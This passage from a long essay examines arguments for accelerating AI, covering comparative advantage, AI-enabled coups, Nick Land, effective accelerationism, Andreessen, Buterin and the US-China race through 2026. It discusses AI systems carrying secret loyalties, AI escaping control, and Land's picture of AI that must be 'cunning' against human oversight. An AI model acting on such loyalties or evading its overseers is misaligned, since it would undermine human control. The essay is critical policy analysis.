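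Hall had offered a reason for optimism, the economic law of comparative advantage. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. Joe still gains by making eight doohickeys in a day and trading them to you for twelve widgets, because he could make only eight widgets himself. People could likewise go on trading with far more productive AIs. But the law doesn't guarantee that the trade will pay enough to live on. If Joe's food and rent cost twenty widgets a day, the twelve he gets from trading won't cover them.

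One reply is that people would own the AIs and could vote to share the proceeds. That may happen, and many citizens who do no paid work today still have pensions and political rights. But Kulveit and his colleagues argue that these rights have so far existed in societies that needed most people's labour. Nobody knows how well they would last in a society that didn't. Countries that depend on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison, but some of their governments pay citizens generously and feel little need to consult them.

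Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI soldiers and officials that obeyed only the head of state would not refuse. The researchers also worried that developers might give AI systems secret loyalties, which would persist as governments and armies adopted those systems, and that a few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems for planning and hacking.

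A Nanny would combine all of these dangers, since it would have the robots and the surveillance, and its builders would know it best. Davidson and his colleagues wanted AI developers and governments to adopt rules against such uses, build systems that refuse to help with a coup, and let several institutions check one another's access. Hall's wish for machines that don't defer to authority looks sensible here. But an AI that refuses a tyrant's orders because of its own moral judgement might also refuse an elected government's lawful orders, and someone has to decide when it should.

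### Change that outruns institutions

Slow institutions can also be a reason for not speeding AI up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. It estimates that the research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, and that of human researchers about 4 per cent. Once the two are equal in size, almost all further growth will come from AI.

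The paper describes a thought experiment in which the history of 1925 to 2025 is squeezed into a decade. The first atomic test would come less than a year after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had only 24 hours to decide. Elections, court cases and diplomacy wouldn't speed up to match the technology. Decision-makers would feel as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

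An advocate of the steward argument can reply that superintelligent advisers would help people keep up. According to the paper, they might help significantly. But some hard decisions, such as those about new weapons, could arrive before an AI that anyone can trust. Other decisions only work if they are made early. For example, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the country that gets ahead will have little reason to agree afterwards.

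The paper does not claim that such rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress. It recommends developing AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, and removing bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using them. It also recommends spreading data centres and access to the best AI across democratic countries, so that no small group can control everyone else. A government could do all of this without hastening superintelligence, and it would benefit more from the new tools if it had more time to learn to use them.

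## Nick Land and effective accelerationism

Unlike Ben Goertzel and Josh Hall, who hoped that machines would govern people well, the British philosopher Nick Land does not expect machines to serve people at all. He describes capitalism and machine intelligence as a single self-reinforcing process that politics can slow only temporarily. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) adopted much of this view in 2022 but also promised abundance, which Land had never done.

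### Land's runaway machine

Land was teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick when he gave a talk called "Meltdown" in the spring of 1994. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he opened by telling an audience of academics, artists and hackers a story in which a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth.

In *Meltdown*, Land describes trade and technology as feeding each other. Markets pay for better machines, the machines enlarge the markets, and the old social order crumbles. Politicians notice and try to regain control. Land calls government at every level the "Human Security System". In his account, AI arrives as a slave, bound by rules like Asimov's and with the police waiting for it, so it "has to be cunning from the start". He predicts that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Much of the text reads like science fiction,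 but Land plainly does not side with the police.

He also gave a timetable. The process would pass through thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so infinitely many thresholds would fit in before 2012, though nothing of the sort happened that year. Two years after this timetable, Yudkowsky used the same kind of arithmetic to fit endless doublings of computer power into three years.

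Land set out the mechanism more soberly in "Teleoplexy" (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off because a room is too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Land thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback. People save part of their income and invest it in better tools, the tools produce more income, and people invest more. He compares this process to an explosion, and government and regulation to attempts to control it.

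Land coined "teleoplexy" for what he thinks capitalism does to human purposes. People build machines to get things they want, such as food or comfort. But a firm that spends its profits on better machines will usually beat one that spends them on its owners' comfort, so in the long run the machines become the system's purpose. Land expects prices to steer investment towards automation and self-improving technology until an intelligence explosion follows. He allows that powerful organisations could divert or abort the process, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI" or a "singleton", which Yudkowsky and Bostrom hoped for but Land lists as ways for the explosion to fail.

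In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Nick Land writes that capitalism has no purpose except its own growth and that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Human welfare is therefore not his reason for wanting acceleration. In 2013, the theorists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams had tried to found a left accelerationism that would turn modern technology against capitalism. Land dismissed the attempt because he thinks capitalism and acceleration are the same thing.

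Land gives readers who care what happens to people no reason to want AI sooner. If he is right about where the process leads, most readers have a strong reason to want it later. It is also unclear why the process would need supporters if nobody can stop it.

Land's criticism of institutions is that events now move faster than societies can make decisions, so by the time a public debate about acceleration begins, it is too late to act on it. The Forethought researchers who considered a century of change compressed into a decade had much the same worry, but they concluded that governments should prepare early. Land finds it funny that anyone still thinks there is time.

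### Democracy as the brake

In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), Land blamed democracy in particular. He drew partly on the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who argued that a hereditary king treats the country as his property and so has some interest in preserving its value, while an elected politician is only a temporary caretaker. A king who owns a forest may leave most of the trees for his heirs, but a president with four years in office gains more by felling them and spending the money on voters, since anything he leaves behind will go to rivals who may use it against him.

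Land concluded that democracies consume what they ought to invest. He pictured modern history as an S-shaped curve in which science and commerce make growth take off, and then groups with enough votes seize more and more of the proceeds until growth levels out. He thought voters were stealing technological progress, among other things, from the future.

The remedy Land discussed came from Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin wanted to turn the state into a company with shareholders and a chief executive. Residents would be customers who could leave but not vote. He cited Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai as the closest modern examples. Land did not expect Western politicians to give up their powers without a catastrophe, and he thought modernity was most likely to continue in China. He also wrote at length about race in the essay, drawing on bloggers who attribute political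 differences between populations partly to inherited traits. In the last part, he looked forward to a "bionic horizon", beyond which people would have redesigned their biology so thoroughly that nobody could tell a population from its technology.

Hoppe had a point that short terms of office lead governments to neglect long-term needs such as bridge maintenance. But a dictator who fears a coup has an even shorter horizon than a president, and Mobutu Sese Seko looted Zaire despite ruling it for 32 years. The history does not fit the S-curve well either. Governments in rich countries spent roughly a tenth of national income in the late nineteenth century and spend around two fifths of it now. If voters' demands slowed technology as much as Land supposes, that increase should have brought technological progress close to a halt, but instead it produced the computer industry he admires. Singapore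 is an impressive example, but few other undemocratic states would support the argument.

The freedom to leave would also do little to protect people who object to a dangerous AI. A resident who dislikes the taxes in one company-state can move to another, but a superintelligence that escaped control would affect every company-state.

### The argument from thermodynamics

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, announced effective accelerationism in May 2022. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several people replied asking what it was. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded a chip company, Extropic.

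*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation". England proposed that matter receiving a steady supply of free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as the energy in sunlight or petrol, tends under some conditions to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat. This raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out into useless warmth.

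The two writers concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They then explained life as a case of this. Two bacteria use up more energy than one, so matter that copies itself does well, and evolution follows. Intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence that directs resources to the ones that use them best. (They credited Land with that last idea. He had also listed "free energy dissipation" among the things that rise with teleoplexy, eight years before e/acc existed.)

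In the final step, this description becomes an aim, which is to follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow, spread and become more intelligent as fast as it can. Beff adds that most free energy lies beyond the Earth and that minds will have to leave biology behind to reach it, which is the role he sees for AI. He calls himself a post-humanist and considers attachment to the human form as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

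The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks. It implies that a process that produces an amount of entropy Δ*S* is more likely to run forwards than backwards by a factor of e^(Δ*S*/*k*), where *k* is a constant of nature. If Δ*S* is 3*k*, the factor is about 20, and for anything as large as an egg it is so large that nobody ever sees one unscramble. But the theorem only compares a process with its own reversal, so it does not imply that the most likely outcome is the one that produces the most entropy. A seam of coal would produce a great deal of entropy by burning, yet it can lie underground for 300 million years because nothing sets it alight.

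The principle also does not favour intelligence in particular. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* summarises e/acc's central idea as the claim that thermodynamics favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. But a burning forest turns free energy into heat much faster than a living one, and a nuclear war would do it faster still.

Even if the physics in Beff's post were entirely correct, it would not establish what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that we cannot deduce what ought to happen from what does happen. A reader made the same point in a comment on the post, describing a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her body should fertilise the soil. The doctor may be right that her body would fertilise the soil, but that is no reason to let her die.

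A critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says that defenders tend to respond to this objection by changing the subject and arguing that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This is a hostile account of their reply, but the reply is common enough to be worth answering. Everyone's mother will die eventually, but it still matters a great deal whether she dies this year or in thirty years. And if growth were inevitable, there would be no need for a movement to promote it.

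Beff's notes suggest a better answer. He argues that societies that use intelligence well will gain resources and spread, and those that stand still will not. On this reading, the physics implies that people who refuse to grow will be replaced by others who do, and that whatever they valued will be lost with them, but it does not establish what is good. This is a serious consideration for a country deciding whether to industrialise. But competition does not preserve the values of those who join in, which was the main point of Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch. Alexander had read Land and accepted much of his account of competition, but wanted to stop the process.

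Unlike Land, Beff wants something worthwhile to survive. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* criticizes him but defends him against the charge that he doesn't care about consciousness. A central disagreement is over his claim that unconscious "zombie" intelligences are nothing to fear because conscious ones would outcompete them. He offers no evidence for this. A chess program can beat every human player, though as far as anyone can tell it isn't conscious. If consciousness uses resources without improving performance, then by Beff's own principle competition would eliminate it.

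### The argument against central control

E/acc also has a political argument, which is much better and doesn't depend on the physics. Its first premise is that regulators are ignorant. Beff argues that they use simple models to predict the effects of their rules, but the economy is chaotic and their information about it is incomplete and outdated. This is close to the Extropians' argument from spontaneous order. But Beff goes further, arguing that even a state that could watch everybody all the time would fail, because its officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person could understand.

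The next premise is that central control suppresses variety. Beff appeals to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Suppose three equally common types leave one, two and three offspring each, for an average of 2. In the next generation the types make up a sixth, a third and a half of the population, and the average rises to about 2.33. If every type had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at 2. Beff concludes that a government that makes every company work the same way will prevent better methods from spreading.

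Verdon also argues that hierarchies are fragile because corruption at the top affects everything below. He has warned that AI safety rules could leave only the state and a few approved companies in control of AI, which they could then use to control everyone else. He prefers many competing centres of power. In the 2022 notes, he liked the idea of "network states", online communities that would acquire territory, write their own laws and compete for members.

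These are reasonable fears, and "AI-Enabled Coups" raises the last of them too. But officials can regulate usefully without understanding the whole economy. Governments that banned lead in petrol did not know how every garage and refinery would adapt, but the lead in children's blood still fell. Fisher's theorem also assumes that the population survives its failures. An AI that escaped control could harm competitors as well as the company that built it, and more variety would then only create more chances for someone to make that mistake.

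The argument about power applies to companies too. Training the most capable systems takes so much money and so many chips that only a few firms can do it, and each is a hierarchy with somebody at the top. Removing regulators would leave these hierarchies in place and take away one of the few outside checks on them. Someone who applied Beff's reasoning about corrupt leaders consistently might want stronger competition law and limits on what a laboratory could do in secret.

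Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) accuses the movement of the authoritarianism it fears, arguing that it subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative it presents as inevitable. The label fits the slogan "accelerate or die" better than it fits people who want hundreds of small competing states, because the slogan leaves a majority that would rather go slowly with no say.

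Not everyone in e/acc shares Beff's cosmic ambitions. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes the movement mainly for its libertarianism, though its writer is more moderate in practice. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, has called himself a moderate Democrat and described e/acc as nonpartisan and concerned with human abundance. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, found this very funny and concluded in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) that e/acc was a centrist accelerationism. Tan wants technology to make people richer, while Beff is content for people to give way to something else. A supporter can hold either view because both lead to the same recommendation for now.

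### Andreessen's manifesto

The movement gained its most powerful ally in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen co-wrote the first widely used web browser and now runs an investment firm with large stakes in AI. He listed Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among his "patron saints", and Crooked Timber's *Accelerationism is Terrorism* (2023) complained that he repeatedly endorsed Land's philosophy. He took the idea of a "techno-capital machine" from Land but described it as working for people and making them rich, whereas Land thinks it uses people only until it can do without them.

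The manifesto is mostly a list of beliefs. Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites several, including that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. Andreessen regards the market as "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence", for much the same reasons that More took from Hayek. He also believes markets are how we look after people we don't know, as when a baker makes bread for strangers.

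He supported this with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their inventions create, while everyone else gets the rest. The estimate is good evidence against the view that technology benefits only its owners. But it is an average over past American inventions, few of which could have killed bystanders, and it doesn't measure how the other 98 per cent is shared out.

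Andreessen wrote that his enemies were bad ideas rather than bad people. He named stagnation, central planning, the precautionary principle, "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability", along with regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. He also named institutions that had once been energetic and truthful but were now, in his view, decaying and blocking progress to stay relevant. He criticized institutions in general and proposed no way to repair them. His list mixes obstacles to competition, such as cartels, with attempts to find out whether a product is safe, and he gave no argument for treating them alike.

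Vice's *Major tech investor calls architect of fascism a saint in unhinged manifesto* quotes Andreessen's most serious claim, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He also called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. Max More had made much the same complaint about drug regulators, and it has force when the technology is a system that finds tumours. But the claim is wrong to include any deceleration. Suppose an AI would save 100,000 lives a year, and a safety test would delay it by six months, so that 50,000 people die who could have been saved. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the system has a flaw that would kill ten million people, and the test would find it, the test saves 100,000 lives on average, twice as many as the delay loses. Andreessen's principle would still rule out the test, because it doesn't take the possible flaw into account.

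Andreessen had made a more careful argument four months earlier, in "Why AI Will Save the World". He used the economist Bruce Yandle's theory that two groups tend to support a regulation, the "Baptists", who sincerely believe it will do good, and the "bootleggers", who expect to profit from it. American bootleggers gained from Prohibition because it closed the legal bars. Andreessen suspected that some large AI companies wanted licensing because small rivals couldn't afford it. That is a real risk, and a reason to look closely at who writes the rules. But the theory applies equally to opponents of regulation, some of whom sincerely value freedom while others own shares in AI companies. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* similarly regards both e/acc and effective altruism as thin philosophical veneers over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

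Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev presented their study of the manifesto at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. They compared it with a statement by Yudkowsky's institute on the dangers of superintelligence and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose members focus mainly on harms that AI already does to marginalised people. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, how it portrays science and technology, and how much choice it leaves people.

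Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding was that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes. Yudkowsky's colleagues expect extinction without a global halt, and DAIR expects worsening inequality without grassroots resistance. Andreessen celebrates the individual builder, but Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that the only path he accepts for everyone is free markets and more technology. They recommend that governments instead record the actual harms and benefits of AI systems, test rules on a small scale and revise them.

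The comparison is helpful on Andreessen, whose praise of freedom fits poorly with his certainty about what free people must choose. But it rests on one text from each camp, and the paper calls it a snapshot. "Deterministic" is also too strong for someone who predicts disaster unless people act, since a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or die is not denying that the patient has a choice. The paper's preferred method, learning from incidents, has the same weakness as More's proactionary principle, because the first serious incident might leave no survivors. The paper acknowledges this objection and answers that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. That is true, but it doesn't settle what a superintelligence would do.

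### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 in the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had made life enormously better and that delay does great harm, and he feared centralized power at least as much as Beff Jezos did. But he thought AI was different from earlier inventions because it might replace humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. He cited a survey in which machine-learning researchers typically put the chance of AI causing extinction at 5 to 10 per cent.

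Vitalik Buterin proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Buterin argued that Switzerland's mountains once gave its people this advantage by making the country hard to conquer, so they could govern themselves with less fear of their neighbours. Better air filters and quick vaccines could offer similar protection against epidemics. Software that is much harder to hack could also help, as could cryptography that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing who they are. By helping people defend themselves, these technologies could reduce their need for a powerful state.

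Buterin combines Bostrom's differential technological development with a libertarian's suspicion of government. Bostrom was willing to consider worldwide surveillance, whereas Buterin wants inventions that would make it unnecessary. Buterin takes the fear of tyranny seriously and still explains why someone might speed up some technologies and not others, which neither Beff nor Andreessen does.

It can be hard to say which technologies are defensive. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both companies that want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them, and who benefits more may depend on who gets it first. Air filters would also be of little use against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin knew this and suggested, much as More had in 2000, that people might eventually have to merge with their machines to keep up.

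In January 2025 he went further and considered how the world might slow AI down in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could withhold it to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The authorisation would cover all the chips or none, so that no government could exempt its friends. This is an ingenious way to give institutions one power and no others. But the bodies would have to agree on when an emergency had begun, and a government that expected to lose by the pause would have a strong reason to build chips that worked without authorisation.

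### The argument over ancestry

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed an origin for ideas like these. They grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in humanity's destiny in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future) under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements share members, money and a hope of creating superior beings, and that this hope descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build AGI. Torres has also described e/acc and those who fear AI as two branches of this family that disagree about the risk but both hope for a future in space.

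Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in Extropian discussions, Goertzel has written a cosmist manifesto, and Verdon's company takes its name from the Extropians' favourite word. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also have a practical reason, independent of this history, for preferring AI built for particular tasks. They argue that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can specify every use of a system that is supposed to do everything.

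James Hughes, a democratic transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, when the acronym was already circulating. They argued that it works like a conspiracy theory by linking people with very different politics and ignoring transhumanism's left-wing tradition. One could also object that the label predicts little about what its members will do. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to AI development and Andreessen considers slowing it a form of murder, so a label that covers both men can't explain either position. Beff contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, which he finds too attached to the human body, and with the parts of effective altruism that oppose AGI.

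The lineage also leaves out Land, who drew mostly on French philosophers and cyberpunk novels, although e/acc took its picture of capitalism as a form of intelligence from him. Gebru and Torres are right that these groups developed in conversation with one another, but that history doesn't determine whether their arguments are good. Beff's thermodynamic argument is weak, and a historical link to eugenics would not make it weaker.

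### The movement in 2026

E/acc has no membership list or agreed programme, so its exact size is unknown. As a literary and philosophical fashion, accelerationism may have passed its peak. In November, the art and theory journal e-flux (2025) published a discussion of whether it was dead, which looks back on "a brief age of manifestos". Yet the title of the February 2026 magazine profile of Land, which Kritik Bakış reposted, calls him Silicon Valley's favourite doomsaying philosopher.

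The movement's ideas have meanwhile reached people in government. Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist language in the White House's January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, though they don't claim to know how it got there. The order treats AI as a race between nations that the United States should win. This fits awkwardly with the movement's founding notes, which warned against letting any central authority steer technology.

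## The argument for speed as national policy

Effective accelerationists distrust central authority, but people who want their country to win an AI race treat their own government as a partner. They distrust rival governments, treaties and the domestic regulators who might slow the work. They argue that their country faces a deadline, because it would be a catastrophe if a hostile state got superintelligence first.

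### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI. According to a course page from Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to get through decades of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence could win as easily, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors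 could find the enemy's submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks. The military scholar Stephen Biddle has argued that technology alone does not explain the result, because the Iraqis also made serious mistakes that better-trained troops would have avoided. The coalition also took more than five months to assemble its forces. An AI that could design a better missile in an afternoon would still need a factory to build it. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and that superhuman hacking might be enough in the meantime. That could happen, but relying on it makes the claim that a lead of only months might be decisive much more speculative.

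Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American methods. In the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought American laboratories were so poorly secured that theft would be trivial. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that never mutiny, and so rule permanently. He admitted that he did not know what the Chinese Communist Party intended, but he didn't want anyone's freedom to depend on its restraint.

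He also took alignment seriously. He thought developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems. A country with a two-year lead would have time to do that, but one with a two-month lead would probably keep racing. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

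This is an argument for being ahead, which is different from going fast. Suppose America would build superintelligence in 2030 and China in 2031. Moving the American date up to 2029 would double the lead, but only if China did not speed up in response. Keeping spies out of the laboratories and advanced chips out of China might instead delay the Chinese date to 2032. That would also create a two-year lead, and it would give everyone a year longer to work on alignment than if America finished in 2029. Aschenbrenner's most urgent recommendation was to lock down the laboratories.

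### The Action Plan and the state laws

The Trump administration framed AI development as a race when it published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July 2025. According to the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan contains over 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The plan's opening, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" American dominance in technology as a "national security imperative".

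Officials had first asked the public for ideas, though not about whether the country should be racing, and received more than 10,000 comments. According to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, they asked which actions would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle it. The administration instead left the work to companies and began removing rules. The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* describes federal agencies searching for regulations to repeal and a proposal to limit AI funding for states with restrictive laws.

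The states had become the main obstacle because Congress had passed so little. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. The plan then tried to get some of the same effect through federal funding. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* quotes its advice that federal funds should not go to "states with burdensome AI regulations". In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework published in 2026 would have Congress override those laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal in July in its entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

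A single federal law would resolve companies' fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules, so the complaint does not justify having no law. The state laws also probably do not slow anyone down much. California's law of September 2025 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Writing those documents is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on a data centre.

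### The campaign money

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. The committee's organisers argued that state laws like his would help China win. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. The same month Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

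These figures are for money raised or promised, not money spent, and they do not show that donors bought any particular vote. But they complicate the complaint that legislators are incapable of governing AI, because the American legislators who tried to write rules faced opponents who had set aside more than $100 million to defeat people like them. If a legislature then passes nothing, it may be because its members don't understand AI, or because they saw what happened to Bores and fear the same.

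### Whether China would stop

The race argument holds only if China will keep developing AI whatever America does. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner described what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AI's importance, so he evidently did not think it was racing yet. Richard Hanania's title, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, raises the worry that an American who announces a race for military supremacy may start one.

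Aschenbrenner could reply that enormous AI revenues would have alerted any government, and by 2026 the United States and China were plainly competing. That doesn't show whether China would stop if America did. If China's leaders would rather win than have both sides stop, no offer will persuade them. They might stop if they are more afraid of an AI that nobody controls, as long as they could be sure America would stop too. Aschenbrenner allowed that the Chinese Communist Party might see AI as a threat to its rule and regulate it heavily, though he wouldn't count on it.

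Nobody has tested this with a serious offer. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in AI. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Liang, 2026), published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, asked whether the two powers could learn to compete and cooperate without a permanent confrontation. Because the magazine is state-run, the article probably reflects what Beijing wants foreigners to hear, but it is poor evidence of what Beijing would give up.

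How far America leads China in AI depends on what one measures. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export policy and gave no measurement. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Both claims may be right, since Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and learn from published research. The Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026.

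Under Aschenbrenner's plan, American developers with a seven-month lead would have only one month left if they took the six-month pause he thought they might need.

### Whether anyone could verify a treaty

Vernor Vinge had thought bans only ensure that someone else gets the technology first. Aschenbrenner gave a more careful reason for doubting treaties, based on how much a cheater stands to gain. If two countries have 1,000 nuclear warheads each and one secretly builds 100 more, little changes, because either could still destroy the other. If both have none and one secretly builds 100, it can dictate terms. An agreement is therefore stable only if cheating gains little. He thought an AI treaty would be unstable because a few months' lead could be decisive, making "breakout," as he called it, too easy.

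Inspection works only if it detects cheating before the cheater has won. If a secret project needs a year and inspectors take two months to find it, the other side has ten months to respond. If the project needs only six weeks, it will be finished before inspectors find it.

Aschenbrenner's own forecasts support his opponents' case. He expected the largest training clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of 100 large nuclear reactors, which no country could hide from satellites. But satellites could not detect better algorithms, a gap one reader also found in Yudkowsky's treaty. Aschenbrenner credited algorithms with at least half of AI's progress, and a country could develop them in a data centre it had declared for other purposes. A treaty would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres or monitoring built into the chips. Both are difficult, but neither is obviously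 harder than getting a defeated rival to accept American rules.

Aschenbrenner thought the second course had worked with nuclear weapons, because America had led in developing them and then used its power to stop them spreading. But in 1946, when America alone had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after five countries had nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers drafted it together. Aschenbrenner also conceded that there would be tremendous incentives to strike first.

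America and China have since made modest agreements. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents, although Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count. In November, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither agreement slows research, and neither government has explained how it would verify the other's compliance. Still, small agreements sometimes come before larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August.

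### Who would spend the lead

The plan also requires the winner to use its lead well. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) took Anthropic's warnings about AI seriously but cautioned against using them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. A robot army that would make a Chinese dictator secure would also make an American president secure. Aschenbrenner replied that he trusted democracies' ways of correcting their errors, not American virtue. That is a good reason to prefer a democracy, provided that its courts, elections and legislatures still work when advanced AI arrives, so it does not justify weakening them during the race.

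A more practical difficulty is that no single company holds America's lead. Several American companies are close behind one another, so if one stops for six months, it will lose to another American company long before it loses to China. To use the national lead for safety, someone has to make them all slow down together, and the obvious candidate is a domestic regulator with the power to do it. People who want a lead for the sake of safety therefore undermine their own plan if they also get rid of the regulators.

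### Voluntary promises

The administration has moved some way towards oversight. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for all AI.) Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", which Trump called "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but said it was only a start.

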